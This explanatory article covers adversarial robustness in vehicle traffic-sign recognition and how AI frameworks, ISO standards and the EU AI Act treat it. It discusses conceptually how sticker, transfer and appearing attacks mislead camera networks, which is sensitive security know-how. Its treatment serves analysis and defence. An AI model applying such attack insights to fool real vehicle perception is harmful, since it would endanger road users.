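# Adversarial robustness as a requirement for vehicle and traffic perception: what the frameworks ask and what tests show

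## What does a vehicle's perception system do, and what is an adversarial example?

Adversarial robustness is how well a machine-learning system keeps its performance when someone alters its input to make it fail. On the road, it mostly concerns cameras and the neural networks that locate signs, lane markings, vehicles and pedestrians in their images. In 2013, two research groups independently found an effective way to compute small changes that make such networks give a wrong answer, according to a taxonomy of attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025). Work on traffic signs followed in 2017. *Adversarial Attacks on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Pavlitska, Lambing and Zöllner, 2023) describes an early experiment in which black and white stickers resembling graffiti caused a network to mistake a stop sign for a speed limit sign.

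Over the past decade, companies, universities and public bodies have also drawn up principles for trustworthy AI. *Trustworthy AI* (Li, Qi and colleagues, 2021) includes robustness among them. It is less clear whether robustness covers deliberate attacks, such as someone using stickers to mislead a car's perception system. That depends partly on how the car turns an image into a decision.

### From camera frame to brake

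As a car approaches a stop sign, its forward camera captures a stream of frames. In each frame, a detector marks the area containing a sign and a classifier identifies the sign's type, though some networks do both at once. Engineers call this function traffic sign recognition (TSR). *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2024) found evidence in manuals and on official websites that at least 13 of the 15 best-selling car brands in the United States in 2023 offer TSR through a windscreen camera.

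Detections flicker from one frame to the next, so the software also tracks objects by linking detections over time, and it keeps an object for a short while after the detector loses it. A planner then decides where the car should stop, and a controller applies the brakes. In *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023) assembled this chain in a simulator and fed it detection rates they had measured on real printed signs.

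The effect of altering a sign depended heavily on distance. At 30 mph the car needs about 15 m to brake. The YOLO v3 detector found an unaltered sign in 80.1% of frames at 20 to 25 m and in every frame closer than that. Altering the sign cut the rate to 38.2% at 20 to 25 m, but only to 90.4% at 15 to 20 m. The tracker was therefore tracking the sign before the car reached the braking point, and the car stopped. None of the five attacks in the experiment made the car overrun the line, although on average they succeeded about 45% of the time against the detectors alone.

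*NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection* (2017) had made a similar observation, reporting that an altered stop sign was still classified correctly in most video frames from an approaching car. But a detector that works in most frames can fail in the few that matter. When the 2023 group redesigned the attacks to account for the vehicle and its braking distance, the rate of stop-line violations rose by around 70%.

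A tracker typically drops a lost object within 3 seconds, but the commercial systems that Wang, Xie and colleagues examined commonly stored a sign's type and position until the car had passed it. To hide a sign from such a system, an attack has to work at every moment when a detection could be stored, whereas an attack that makes a false sign appear has to work only once. If there are ten such moments, independent of one another, and the attack works at each with a probability of 90%, the sign stays hidden in about 35% of approaches (0.9 to the tenth power), while a false sign is almost certain to register.

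Additional data can correct some errors. Lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses, can confirm that an obstacle is in the road. But it cannot correct a misread sign because, as Pavlitska and colleagues point out, only the camera can read signs. The car can also compare the camera's result with speed limits stored in a digital map, but the map will not include a sign that a road crew put up that morning.

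The consequences of misreading a sign depend on who is driving. With driver assistance, a person drives or supervises throughout, and traffic sign recognition (TSR) may only show a symbol on the dashboard or sound a warning, though some cars also adjust their speed. In automated driving, the system performs the whole driving task within its operational design domain (ODD), the roads, weather and speeds for which its makers designed it. If that system misses a stop sign, there may be no human to correct the mistake.

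Roadside traffic systems use related neural networks to process images from cameras on poles and gantries. These systems count vehicles for signal timing, detect stopped cars in tunnels or read number plates. A road authority or its contractor usually runs them, and vehicle approval rules do not ordinarily apply to them.

### The definition

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered on purpose so that a model gives a wrong output. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave the idea the mathematical form that much later work uses. In slightly simplified symbols, the attacker solves this problem:

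maximise L(x + d, y) over all changes d with ‖d‖ ≤ e

Here x is the image, written as a list of pixel values, and y is its correct label. L is the loss, a number that grows as the model's answer gets worse. The change to the image is d, and e is the perturbation budget, the largest change the test allows. The bars denote a measure of the change's size, often the largest change to any single pixel value. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) changed the answer of the image classifier GoogLeNet with a budget of only 0.007, which corresponds to the smallest step an 8-bit image can record.

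The definition needs a budget, because without one an attacker could paste a picture of a cow over the stop sign and the model would be right to change its answer. Mądry and colleagues wanted the allowed changes to keep an image looking much the same to a person, and they treated a limit per pixel as one workable choice among several. That limit fits stickers badly, because a sticker covers a small area but can change the pixels there by any amount. The formula still applies to stickers with a different set of allowed changes, but a proof or score for faint changes over the whole image does not carry over to them.

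Attacks also differ in the error they cause. An untargeted attack succeeds with any wrong label, while a targeted attack must produce the label the attacker chose. Attacks on detectors include hiding attacks, which make a real sign disappear from the output, and appearing attacks, which produce a sign where there is none.

### Why random noise does less harm

A network that copes with heavy random speckle often fails on a faint pattern chosen by an attacker, and a simple model shows why. A linear classifier multiplies each of the n pixel values by a weight and adds up the results. An attacker who may shift every pixel by e can shift each one in the direction that raises the sum. Goodfellow and colleagues put the total increase at e × m × n, where m is the average size of a weight. Random shifts of the same size raise the sum about as often as they lower it, so they mostly cancel, and their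 net effect grows only with the square root of n.

A sign image of 30 by 30 pixels in three colours has 2,700 values. If the weights are similar in size, the attacker's pattern moves the sum about 52 times as far as a typical random one, because 52 is roughly the square root of 2,700. *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (2015) proves this square-root relation for linear classifiers. *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓp and Gaussian noise* (2018) finds a gap of about the same order in a deep network trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs.

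In *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers*, Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2023) compared adversarial attacks with random changes to images of traffic signs. They trained small networks to tell pairs of German sign types apart, and the typical network was right on about 98.5% of test images. An attack could flip the answer on 77% of the images. They then applied 2,000 random changes to each vulnerable image, each up to twice as large as the smallest successful attack on that image. At least one of these changes flipped the answer on only 0.36% of the vulnerable images. That share rose to about 5% when the changes were up to five times as large as the smallest successful attack, and to 36% when they were up to ten times as large. Testing with only moderate random noise would therefore miss most of these vulnerabilities.

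Researchers have reached no consensus on why trained networks have this weakness, as *Physical Adversarial Attacks For Camera-based Smart Systems* (2023) notes. Goodfellow and colleagues attributed it to the largely linear behaviour of neural networks. The same paper illustrates their account with a linear classifier in which shifts of 0.5 per pixel raise the probability of a class from 12% to 82%. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports measurements that count against this account, since networks behaved far from linearly even close to an image, and more so in the direction of an attack than in a random one. The linear sum is therefore best treated as an intuition. The argument from the number of dimensions does not depend on it, because the proofs by Sutton and colleagues also cover curved boundaries between classes, provided that the boundary does not bend too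 sharply.

### What the attacker knows and can touch

A threat model describes what the attacker wants, knows and can change. NIST calls an attack white-box when the attacker has full knowledge of the system, including its architecture and training data. A black-box attacker knows little or nothing about the system's internals and may at most be able to submit inputs and observe the outputs. In a gray-box attack, the attacker has partial knowledge, such as the architecture but not the trained parameters. Although an attacker may be unlikely to have full knowledge of a car with secret software, NIST's reason for white-box testing is to learn how the system fares against the worst case.

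Black-box attackers mainly either query the model repeatedly, adjusting the input as they go, or use a transfer attack, which they prepare on a substitute model and then use on the target. Recent query methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries. Transfer attacks can work partly because separately trained networks tend to learn overlapping boundaries between classes. Wang, Xie and colleagues considered them the most realistic threat to commercial traffic sign recognition, because manufacturers keep these systems closed and no general method exists for reverse-engineering them. In their tests, attacks that succeeded against academic models seldom worked on cars.

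Attacks also differ in whether they alter the numbers that reach the model (a digital attack) or the object in front of the camera (a physical attack). Li and colleagues illustrate the difference with face recognition, where anyone can put on patterned glasses but few people can edit an image in a system's memory. Physical attacks have their own difficulty, because the effect has to survive changes of distance, angle and light as well as the limits of the camera. Pavlitska and colleagues list stickers, whole printed signs, shadows and a translucent film on the lens among the forms that researchers have tried. A digital result shows how a network responds to an input, but not whether anyone could present that input to a moving car.

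These attacks all target a model that has already been trained. Attackers can also tamper with the training data, which NIST calls poisoning and treats as a separate class of attack with its own countermeasures.

### Natural and adversarial robustness

Most perception problems on the road come from ordinary conditions that degrade the image, such as rain, low sun, a dirty lens or a faded sign. Natural robustness describes how well a system maintains its performance under these conditions. *Causality-Driven Audits of Model Robustness* (2024) distinguishes it by the absence of an explicit attacker. *An Investigation of Visual Foundation Models Robustness* (2025) includes changes in lighting and weather, as well as sensor damage, which can blur or pixelate an image.

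Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, put the contrast into two formulas. With f(x) for the model's answer to image x and P for probability, they read roughly as follows:

corruption robustness = the average, over common corruptions c, of P[f(c(x)) = y]

adversarial robustness = the lowest value of P[f(x + d) = y] over all d within the budget

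Robustness to common corruptions is measured as an average, while adversarial robustness concerns the worst case. To measure the average, Hendrycks and Dietterich built a test set with 15 kinds of corruption, such as snow, fog and motion blur, each at five levels of severity. *Causality-Driven Audits of Model Robustness* criticizes tests of this type for applying corruptions one at a time, because several occur together in many real settings.

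Robustness to attacks and robustness to ordinary disturbances can overlap. Hendrycks and Dietterich found that one method developed against attacks also made a network more robust to ordinary disturbances, even though attackers had already found a way around it. The appearance of a change doesn't show which kind of robustness is at stake, because the difference is whether someone chose the change in order to cause the error. Pavlitska and colleagues describe attacks that imitate raindrops, while Li and colleagues mention that a car's lidar may pick up laser beams from other vehicles, which is artificial interference that nobody intended as an attack.

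Hendrycks and Dietterich remarked, however, that researchers often used "robustness" and "adversarial robustness" interchangeably. A reader from vehicle engineering may well think of weather first. A requirement that a system be robust, without further detail, can therefore mean quite different tests to different people.

### Frameworks, laws, standards and type approval

Such requirements appear in four kinds of document or procedure, and they do not bind in the same way.

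A framework is a set of principles or recommended practices from a public body, an international organisation or a company. It is binding only if a law or contract makes it so. NIST's taxonomy, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), is guidance of this sort, intended to inform other standards and practice guides.

A law binds everyone within its scope, and authorities can enforce it by issuing fines or taking a product off the market. Laws often describe the required result in general terms and leave others to decide how to prove it has been achieved.

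Technical standards often supply that method. Experts agree on them in bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) or Germany's DIN. *A Survey of Neural Network Robustness Assessment in Image Recognition* (Wang, Ai and colleagues, 2024) cites a DIN specification that separates adversarial robustness from robustness to corrupted data. Standards are voluntary in themselves, but they gain legal weight when a law refers to them. In the European Union, if a company follows a harmonised standard, one cited in the EU's Official Journal, its product is presumed to conform with the law.

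Type approval is the official approval that a vehicle model or system needs before it may be sold. The approval authority checks only what the applicable regulations list. In the United States, manufacturers instead certify their own vehicles against federal safety standards.

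## What do trustworthy-AI frameworks mean by robustness?

Under all the main frameworks for trustworthy AI, a system should keep working when conditions change. The frameworks differ on whether those conditions include attacks, and none specifies how much performance a system must keep.

### The European guidelines and their checklist

In 2018 the European Commission set up the independent High-Level Expert Group on AI. The group's *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* of April 2019 use "robust" in a broad and a narrower sense. In the broad sense, trustworthy AI must be lawful, ethical and robust, and robustness is both technical and social. The narrower sense appears in "technical robustness and safety", one of seven requirements. According to the European Commission's page *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI*, this requirement means that systems should be resilient, secure, accurate,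 reliable and reproducible, with a fallback plan in case something goes wrong.

The High-Level Expert Group on AI's *Assessment List for Trustworthy AI (ALTAI)* (2020) turns the group's seven requirements into questions that an organisation can answer about its own system. It extends technical robustness to changes in the operating environment and to people or machines that may interact with the system "in an adversarial manner". It includes security under robustness, along with safety, accuracy and reliability, so it treats attacks as a robustness problem.

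ALTAI's questions on attack cover data poisoning, model inversion (which it defines as inferring the model's parameters) and model evasion. Stickers on road signs are a form of evasion because they change the input to a finished model. ALTAI explains evasion as "classifying the data according to the attacker's will", which fits a targeted attack better than one that makes a car miss a sign. Developers also state whether they have red-teamed the system (had people attack it as a test) and how long they will supply security updates.

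A developer can answer all these questions without achieving any particular result, because ALTAI lets each developer define the risks, risk metrics and risk levels for the use case. If testers fooled a company's sign reader in 60% of attempts, the company could still truthfully report that it had red-teamed the system. The High-Level Expert Group on AI does not guarantee that a system assessed with the list meets the seven requirements. It intended the questions to encourage reflection and action within organisations.

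### The OECD and NIST

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) revised its Recommendation on AI on 3 May 2024, partly because of generative AI. One of its principles covers robustness, security and safety together. Under it, AI systems should function appropriately in normal use, in foreseeable use or misuse, and in other adverse conditions, without posing unreasonable safety or security risks. The revision added that people should be able to override, repair or safely decommission a system that risks causing undue harm.

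The principle does not explicitly mention attacks. "Misuse" is an awkward word for putting a sticker on a stop sign, because the person who does it is not using the car's AI system. "Other adverse conditions" can include the sticker, but a developer could also read the phrase as covering only conditions like rain and glare.

NIST, by contrast, deals with attacks mainly under security. Its AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide from 2023, groups robustness with validity and reliability. It defines robustness as the ability to maintain performance "under a variety of circumstances", a definition taken from ISO/IEC TS 5723, a vocabulary of trustworthiness. Adversarial examples and data poisoning appear under a separate characteristic, "secure and resilient". A carmaker following this structure might assign errors caused by fog to its perception engineers and errors caused by adversarial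 stickers to its security team, although both problems concern the same network and may call for the same retraining.

### The international standards

Two joint standards from ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) define robustness for AI systems. ISO/IEC 22989, which supplies the vocabulary, defines it as the ability of a system to maintain its level of performance under any circumstances. The 2022 draft of ISO/IEC 25059, which describes the qualities of a good AI system, changed "ability" to "degree". Wang, Ai and colleagues, in their survey of robustness assessment, take the change as a sign that robustness should be measurable. The draft also lists circumstances that the definition covers, including unseen, biased, adversarial or invalid data, external interference and harsh environmental conditions. Robustness under ISO/IEC 25059 therefore includes maintaining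 performance when a system is attacked through its input.

ISO/IEC TR 24028, a 2020 technical report, describes robustness more specifically for classifiers. A robust classifier gives consistent answers for known inputs and for inputs that do not differ much from them. This resembles a perturbation budget, but the report sets no numerical limit on the difference.

These documents also differ on how robustness relates to reliability. ISO/IEC 25059 makes robustness a part of reliability, alongside fault tolerance, while ISO/IEC 22989 and TR 24028 treat reliability as a part of robustness. A supplier who promises a "reliable" sign reader may therefore have promised robustness under ISO/IEC 25059 but only part of it under the other two.

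The German specification mentioned earlier, DIN SPEC 92001-2, treats robustness to attack as a matter of security and robustness to corrupted data as a matter of safety. This division is hard to maintain in a car, where a misread sign can cause a crash whether the error came from mud or a sticker. Wang, Ai and colleagues conclude that research and practice often treat robustness and security as equivalent. But security covers more than robustness. Someone who copies a carmaker's model has breached its security, even though the model in the car still reads signs as well as before.

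| Document | Wording in brief | Does it name deliberate attack? | Where attack belongs | Metric or threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ethics Guidelines (2019) | Resilient, secure, safe, accurate, reliable and reproducible | Yes | Robustness | None |
| High-Level Expert Group on AI, ALTAI (2020) | Behaves reliably and as intended, also amid change or adversarial interaction | Yes: poisoning, evasion and inversion | Robustness | Developers define their own metrics; no threshold |
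| OECD principle (2024) | Functions appropriately in normal use, foreseeable use or misuse, and other adverse conditions | Not by name | One principle for robustness, security and safety | None |
| NIST AI Risk Management Framework (2023) | Maintains performance under a variety of circumstances | Yes: adversarial examples and poisoning | Security | None |
| ISO/IEC 22989 | Ability to maintain performance under any circumstances | Not in the definition | The definition leaves it open | None |
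| ISO/IEC 25059 | Degree to which a system can maintain performance under any circumstances | Yes: adversarial data | Robustness, as a part of reliability | A "degree", but no unit or threshold |
| ISO/IEC TR 24028 (2020) | Consistent answers for known inputs and similar ones | Not in the definition | A separate list of AI security threats | None |

### "Under any circumstances"

No system meets the ISO definition if we take the definition literally. A camera cannot read a sign covered in snow, whatever software it runs. Systems also fail to meet the definition when the image is completely clear.

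Suppose a sign reader classifies one photograph as a speed limit of 50 and another, of the same size, as 80. The first photograph can be turned into the second in rounds, with each pixel value changing by at most one step per round. An 8-bit image has 256 possible values per pixel and colour, so this takes at most 255 rounds. The classification is 50 at the start and 80 at the end, so it must change between two consecutive images that a person could not tell apart.

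The argument applies to every classifier that gives more than one answer. Leino and colleagues, whose work Wang, Ai and colleagues summarise, also concluded that a useful classifier cannot be robust at every point, because some inputs always lie next to a boundary between classes. They proposed a classifier that may decline to answer. If it declines near every boundary, no two inputs within a chosen distance of each other receive different labels. A sign reader built this way would show no speed limit when the image is too close to a boundary, but a change smaller than the chosen distance would never make it show 80 instead of 50.

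Cars will probably never encounter most of the images halfway between two signs, which look like double exposures. But excluding them means choosing which circumstances count, and the ISO definition has no practical meaning until someone makes that choice. NIST's "a variety of circumstances" is at least achievable, though rain and sunshine alone would satisfy it. The list in ISO/IEC 25059 includes adversarial data without stating how strong the attack should be, so a company could run one weak attack and consider the requirement met.

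The phrase "maintain its level of performance" causes another difficulty, because it describes a comparison. Zhang and colleagues, also covered in the survey, define robustness as the difference between how often a system is right with and without a disturbance. In symbols:

loss of performance = (share correct on unchanged inputs) − (share correct on changed inputs)

If robustness is measured by how much accuracy drops when conditions change, a sign reader that is right 60% of the time in both sunshine and rain is perfectly robust to rain but useless. A robustness figure therefore needs an accuracy figure beside it, and ALTAI places questions on accuracy under the same requirement as those on robustness.

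### Robustness of what, and to what

Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues (2025) argue in *Lost in Vagueness* that robustness can be assessed only after someone decides which aspect of performance must stay stable ("robustness of what") and which changes the system must withstand ("robustness to what"). In their view, robustness is therefore not a fixed property of a system. They build on the work of the philosophers Freiesleben and Grote, who describe robustness as a relation between a target, something that modifies it, a domain and a tolerance.

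The choice of performance measure depends on which mistakes do the most harm. Tamponi and colleagues give the example of a filter that selects videos that are safe for children. Its makers would rather lose some harmless videos than let a harmful one through, so they care most about precision, the share of selected videos that are safe. A shop may accept false alarms if its system catches most thieves, so it cares more about recall, the share of thieves that the system finds. A disturbance can lower one of these measures without lowering the other.

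The use case, the data and the model then help to decide which changes matter. The use case covers the task and the surroundings in which the system will work. The data determine what the model could learn and which disturbances make sense, since blurring applies to images but not to text. The model matters because designs differ in which changes cause them to fail. For example, batch normalisation, a common technique that rescales values inside a network during training, improves accuracy but makes some models easier to attack.

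*Lost in Vagueness* illustrates the point with two medical studies that used convolutional neural networks, a standard type for images, to detect disease. In the kidney cancer study, researchers ran six attacks at three strengths each. In the tuberculosis study, researchers trained a network on chest X-rays from a hospital in China and tested it on images from the United States. Both groups could report a result on "robustness", although they had measured different things.

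The comparison shows how much two tests can differ, but it is weaker evidence that the context required them to differ. Someone could just as well attack the chest X-rays, or test the kidney network on patients from another country. If developers need no independent reason for leaving out a disturbance, they could cite context to avoid a difficult test. Tamponi and colleagues consider protection against adversarial attacks crucial for self-driving cars, though not necessarily for an epidemiologist who forecasts the spread of a virus.

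### A speed-limit reader

As an example of their scheme, suppose a car with a device that reads speed limits passes 1,000 signs in each of three conditions. The figures below are invented.

| Condition | Read correctly | Missed | Misread | Correct, as a share of all signs | Correct, as a share of limits shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear day | 970 | 20 | 10 | 97.0% | 99.0% |
| Fog | 900 | 95 | 5 | 90.0% | 99.4% |
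| Stickers | 940 | 20 | 40 | 94.0% | 95.9% |

Whether the sign reader is robust to fog depends on how performance is measured. Fog reduces the share of all signs that the car reads correctly, and by more than the stickers do. It does not reduce the share of displayed limits that are right, because the reader mostly displays no limit when fog obscures the sign. The stickers quadruple the number of wrong limits.

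The use case helps to choose the column. If the device only puts a symbol on the dashboard, a driver who still watches the road is no worse off with a missed sign than without the device. If the car adjusts its own speed, misreading 30 as 80 is much worse than missing the sign. The use case also specifies the country, road types and speeds, which make up much of the operational design domain.

A network trained on German signs photographed by day has had no chance to learn the rectangular signs used in the United States, or illuminated signs over a motorway at night. These gaps need testing before attacks are considered. Tamponi and colleagues note that poor training data can also make a network look more robust to weak attacks than it is.

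An assessor can learn less from the model alone here, because the network is only one part of the device. In the simulator experiment on stop signs described earlier, the five original attacks often fooled the detectors, but none made the car overrun the line. An assessor who considered only use case, data and model could miss this difference between detector errors and the car's behavior, unless "use case" includes the rest of the vehicle.

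Once these choices are made, a requirement might read as follows, again with invented numbers: "On German motorways and country roads in daylight, the car shows the wrong speed limit for at most 1 sign in 100, even if an attacker without access to its software covers up to 5% of each sign with stickers." An engineer can test this requirement and a critic can argue that 5% is too little, which they can't do if it only says "under any circumstances".

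### ALTAI applied to an emergency brake

Borg, Bronson and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring the Assessment List for Trustworthy AI in the Context of Advanced Driver-Assistance Systems*, applied ALTAI to their system SMIRK, an open-source research prototype that brakes a car for pedestrians. When its radar detects an object that the car would hit in less than 4 seconds, SMIRK passes a camera image to a neural network, and the car brakes if the network finds a pedestrian. A component called a safety cage rejects images that are too unlike the training data.

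The group answered ALTAI's questions as an imagined supplier selling SMIRK to a carmaker. Two of the eight members wrote a draft, two revised it with ethics in mind, and four checked it from an industry perspective. The answers describe what such a supplier ought to do, since no real company had to follow them.

Borg and colleagues found all 21 main questions on technical robustness and safety relevant but very broad, and noted that the developer has to argue that its measures are sufficient. They wanted ALTAI to refer to existing safety and security standards. The fit was more mixed for the other requirements. Questions about emotional attachment or about confusing a machine with a human did not apply to a brake that does not converse with the driver. Accessibility was a matter for the carmaker, who designs the dashboard. The team set aside the whole requirement on society and the environment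 because a supplier of one component cannot settle such matters alone. Most of the accountability questions repeated earlier ones.

The team also called the detailed questions on attack somewhat redundant. It reasoned that ALTAI already has a question on security certification, and that a supplier certified under ISO/SAE 21434, the cybersecurity standard for road vehicles, would have dealt with attacks and penetration testing. This is its most questionable finding. The planned certification included audits by machine-learning experts, and the paper mentions data poisoning and model inversion as subjects for them. It does not mention evasion, the type of attack that would put a misleading image in front of SMIRK's camera. ALTAI draws developers' attention to evasion in the question that the team found redundant.

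In a hazard workshop, the SMIRK team concluded that braking for a pedestrian who is not there is more dangerous than missing one, because the driver can still brake for a missed pedestrian but may not be able to prevent a collision from behind. In Tamponi and colleagues' terms, the performance to protect is therefore the absence of false alarms. An attacker would want an appearing attack, which makes the system detect a nonexistent pedestrian, and would presumably need a solid object as well as a picture, because the radar has to react first. ALTAI prompts developers to consider entry points for attacks, but it does not help them work out a scenario like this.

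Borg and colleagues concluded that a version of SMIRK could comply with ALTAI, and that appropriate safety and security certification would be enough. They did not attack the network or measure how often it would fail. Their exercise covered one prototype and an imaginary supplier, so it cannot show how companies in general use the list, but it does show that a competent team can complete ALTAI in good faith without producing any figure for robustness under attack.

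### Should a general framework contain thresholds?

Supporters of general frameworks can defend the missing numbers by arguing that one document may have to cover cars, hospitals and banks, and no single error rate suits them all. A fixed attack test would also become outdated quickly as attackers found better methods. ALTAI's introduction presents the list as flexible, so that organisations can select from it and add to it to suit their sector.

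Borg and colleagues recommended that groups of engineers and ethicists write versions of ALTAI for each field. They point to a precedent in safety standards, where the general standard IEC 61508 gave rise to separate standards for different industries, including ISO 26262 for cars. ISO 26262 rates a hazard by its severity, by how often people are exposed to it and by how well a driver can control it, a criterion that would mean little in a chemical plant.

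Developers can also improve a metric in ways that harm the quality it was supposed to represent, or the system's main task, as *Specification Overfitting in Artificial Intelligence* (Roth, Luz de Araujo and colleagues, 2024) describes. For example, a team could train a sign reader against the sticker pattern used in an official test until it passed, while a different pattern still fooled it and it got worse at reading clean signs. Roth and colleagues found that, of 74 research papers that measured an additional property such as fairness or robustness, 62 tried to improve the measurement, but only 48 examined how the attempt affected other measurements. Of the 74, 59 gave no advice on how developers should use such results.

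This is a good reason to use several metrics and revise them, but a weaker reason to leave metrics out of a general framework, because a threshold set by the car industry is just as easy to game as one set by an international body.

The defence also depends on the sectors producing more specific standards. In late 2025, Tamponi and colleagues found that European work on robustness standards was still mostly general and focused on neural networks as a single category, so they proposed layers of increasingly specific standards. Some narrower documents do exist. The AI Standards Hub lists IEEE 3129-2023, a standard for AI-based image recognition services that specifies tests for both interference and adversarial attacks. It is specific to image recognition but not limited to one industry.

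The case for abstraction, where it holds, only justifies leaving out numerical thresholds. A framework for every sector can still state that robustness includes resistance to deliberate attack, and it can require developers to describe their threat model and report their test results. ALTAI covers deliberate attack and part of what developers would report, but not the test results. With those results, a sector body could decide that misreading one speed limit in a hundred is tolerable for a dashboard display but not for a car that sets its own speed.

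## What does the EU AI Act require, and does it apply to vehicles?

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act (Regulation 2024/1689) requires high-risk AI systems to be robust, and it explicitly mentions adversarial examples. A system is high-risk if it is a safety component of certain products that EU law already regulates, or if it has one of the sensitive uses listed in Annex III, which range from employment to road traffic. The requirement will apply directly to some roadside cameras from December 2027, but not to the cameras in cars, because the Act leaves vehicles to their own approval rules.

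### Article 15, paragraph by paragraph

Article 15(1) sets the general requirement that high-risk systems achieve "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" and perform consistently in those respects throughout their lifecycle, according to the European Commission's *Article 15* page. The paragraph gives no figures, and the Act does not define robustness.

Under paragraph 2, the Commission must encourage others to develop benchmarks and methods for measuring accuracy and robustness. The paragraph does not mention cybersecurity by name, although its phrase "any other relevant performance metrics" could include it.

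Paragraph 3 requires the provider, the company that puts the system on the market under its own name, to state accuracy levels and metrics in the instructions for use. Under Article 13, the instructions must also include the levels of robustness and cybersecurity that the provider has tested. A road authority that buys a camera system should therefore learn from the manual how the system performed, but the provider chooses the tests until a standard prescribes them.

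Paragraph 4 requires a system to be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults and inconsistencies in the system or its environment, especially those that arise when it interacts with people or other systems. The provider must take technical and organisational measures, and may use backup or fail-safe plans. Recital 75, in the Act's preamble, gives the example of a system that safely stops operating when it encounters certain anomalies. A sign reader could do this by showing no speed limit when a sign looks unlike anything in its training data.

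The same paragraph requires providers to eliminate the risk of feedback loops, or reduce it as far as possible, in systems that keep learning after they are on the market. Suppose a sign reader learns from a shared map, and cars with the same reader supply the map's data. One misread sign could then enter the map and teach every reader the same error.

Under paragraph 5, a high-risk system must also be resilient when unauthorised outsiders try to exploit its weaknesses to change how it is used, what it outputs or how well it performs. Where appropriate, the provider's technical solutions must include measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control attacks. The paragraph lists poisoned training data, poisoned pre-trained components, confidentiality attacks, model flaws and adversarial examples, which it describes as "inputs designed to cause the AI model to make a mistake".

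Article 15 is therefore clearer than the OECD principle, which never mentions attacks. But like the voluntary frameworks, it does not specify which attacks a system must withstand, how large a change the attacker may make, or how often the system may fail.

### Two separate duties

Nolte, Rateike and Finck argue in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) that "robustness" in paragraph 4 concerns unintentional causes, while "cybersecurity" in paragraph 5 concerns deliberate ones. On this reading, natural robustness falls under paragraph 4 and adversarial robustness under paragraph 5.

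The law's history supports this reading. The 2019 ethics guidelines included resilience to attack in technical robustness, and the Commission's 2020 White Paper still listed it under "robustness and accuracy". The Commission's first draft of the Act, in 2021, moved it to cybersecurity. Recital 27 of the final Act still includes resistance to attempts to alter a system under "technical robustness", which Nolte and colleagues consider a remnant of the earlier approach.

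The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act in July 2026, also supports this reading. Its recital 37 lists "poor robustness or accuracy" and "vulnerabilities to attacks by third parties" as separate risks. No court has had to decide whether the reading is correct, because Article 15 does not yet apply.

The EU Cybersecurity Act of 2019 uses a broader concept of cybersecurity than the AI Act, one that includes unintentional threats. Yet under Article 42 of the AI Act, a certificate issued under the Cybersecurity Act can show compliance with the cybersecurity requirements of Article 15, to the extent that it covers them. An assessor could therefore be working with a different definition of cybersecurity from the one in the AI Act.

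Providers can also rely on the Cyber Resilience Act, which regulates products with digital elements. Recital 19 of the Omnibus confirms that a system meeting that Act's essential requirements counts as compliant with Article 15's cybersecurity requirements, but only as far as the manufacturer's declaration covers them. A camera with encrypted connections and signed software updates could still misread a sign with a sticker on it, so it matters whether the declaration covers adversarial examples.

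### What follows for a sticker on a sign

If a sticker on a 50 sign makes a camera read 80, which paragraph applies depends on the sticker's purpose, even if the images are identical. A sticker designed to mislead cameras is an adversarial example under paragraph 5, while one that a football supporter put there to advertise a club is an irregularity in the environment under paragraph 4.

Nolte and colleagues point out that the Act's wording for unintentional causes, "as resilient as possible", is stricter than its wording for attacks, "resilient". They suggest this is because providers have more control over errors and faults than over what attackers do. This explanation works for a software fault but not for the sticker, because the provider controls neither the supporter nor the attacker, only how the system responds to the image.

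The stricter wording also applies to the easier problem. A sticker in an arbitrary place will usually do less harm than one whose pattern and position an attacker has optimised, just as random noise does less harm than a calculated pattern. A provider could therefore do well on the stricter requirement and still have a system that is easy to attack.

Paragraph 4 requires organisational as well as technical measures, but paragraph 5 mentions only technical ones. Regularly inspecting road signs and removing both kinds of sticker would be an organisational measure. Nolte and colleagues find it unclear whether providers must take such measures against attacks. This uncertainty matters less in practice because Article 26 requires deployers, the organisations that use a system, to take technical and organisational measures to ensure that they follow the instructions for use.

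Paragraph 5 also distinguishes "AI specific vulnerabilities" from other weaknesses without defining them. Nolte and colleagues propose a thought experiment in which a system that follows rules written by people replaces the AI model. If the vulnerability disappears, it is specific to AI. A faint pattern calculated from a neural network's weights would probably not affect a rule-based sign reader, so it exploits an AI-specific vulnerability. A 3 repainted as an 8 would fool the rule-based reader too, as well as a human driver. For graffiti-like stickers, the answer depends on which rule-based reader one imagines.

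### How much resilience is enough?

Other parts of the Act limit the requirement that systems be "as resilient as possible", which taken literally would oblige providers to make every small improvement, whatever the burden. Under Article 8, the required level depends on the system's intended purpose and the generally acknowledged state of the art. Article 9 provides for an appropriate balance between requirements and allows for some remaining risk. Nolte and colleagues conclude that the law does not require complete protection, which they consider unattainable because nobody can foresee every attack and attackers adapt to each defence.

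Because the Act refers to the state of the art, whether a provider's system complies can change as defences improve. If no known defence reliably stops a well-designed sticker, a sign reader that fails against it may still comply, but it may no longer do so once an effective defence becomes common.

The word "consistently" is also hard to interpret. Nolte and colleagues suggest that performance could count as consistent if it has low variance over time, meaning that a measured quality such as accuracy stays close to its average, but they add that the Act sets no limit for the variance. A sign reader with unchanged software may read clean signs equally well for ten years, but its success rate under attack will fall if attackers find better methods. To keep performance under attack consistent, the provider would then have to repeat its tests with new attacks and probably update the model.

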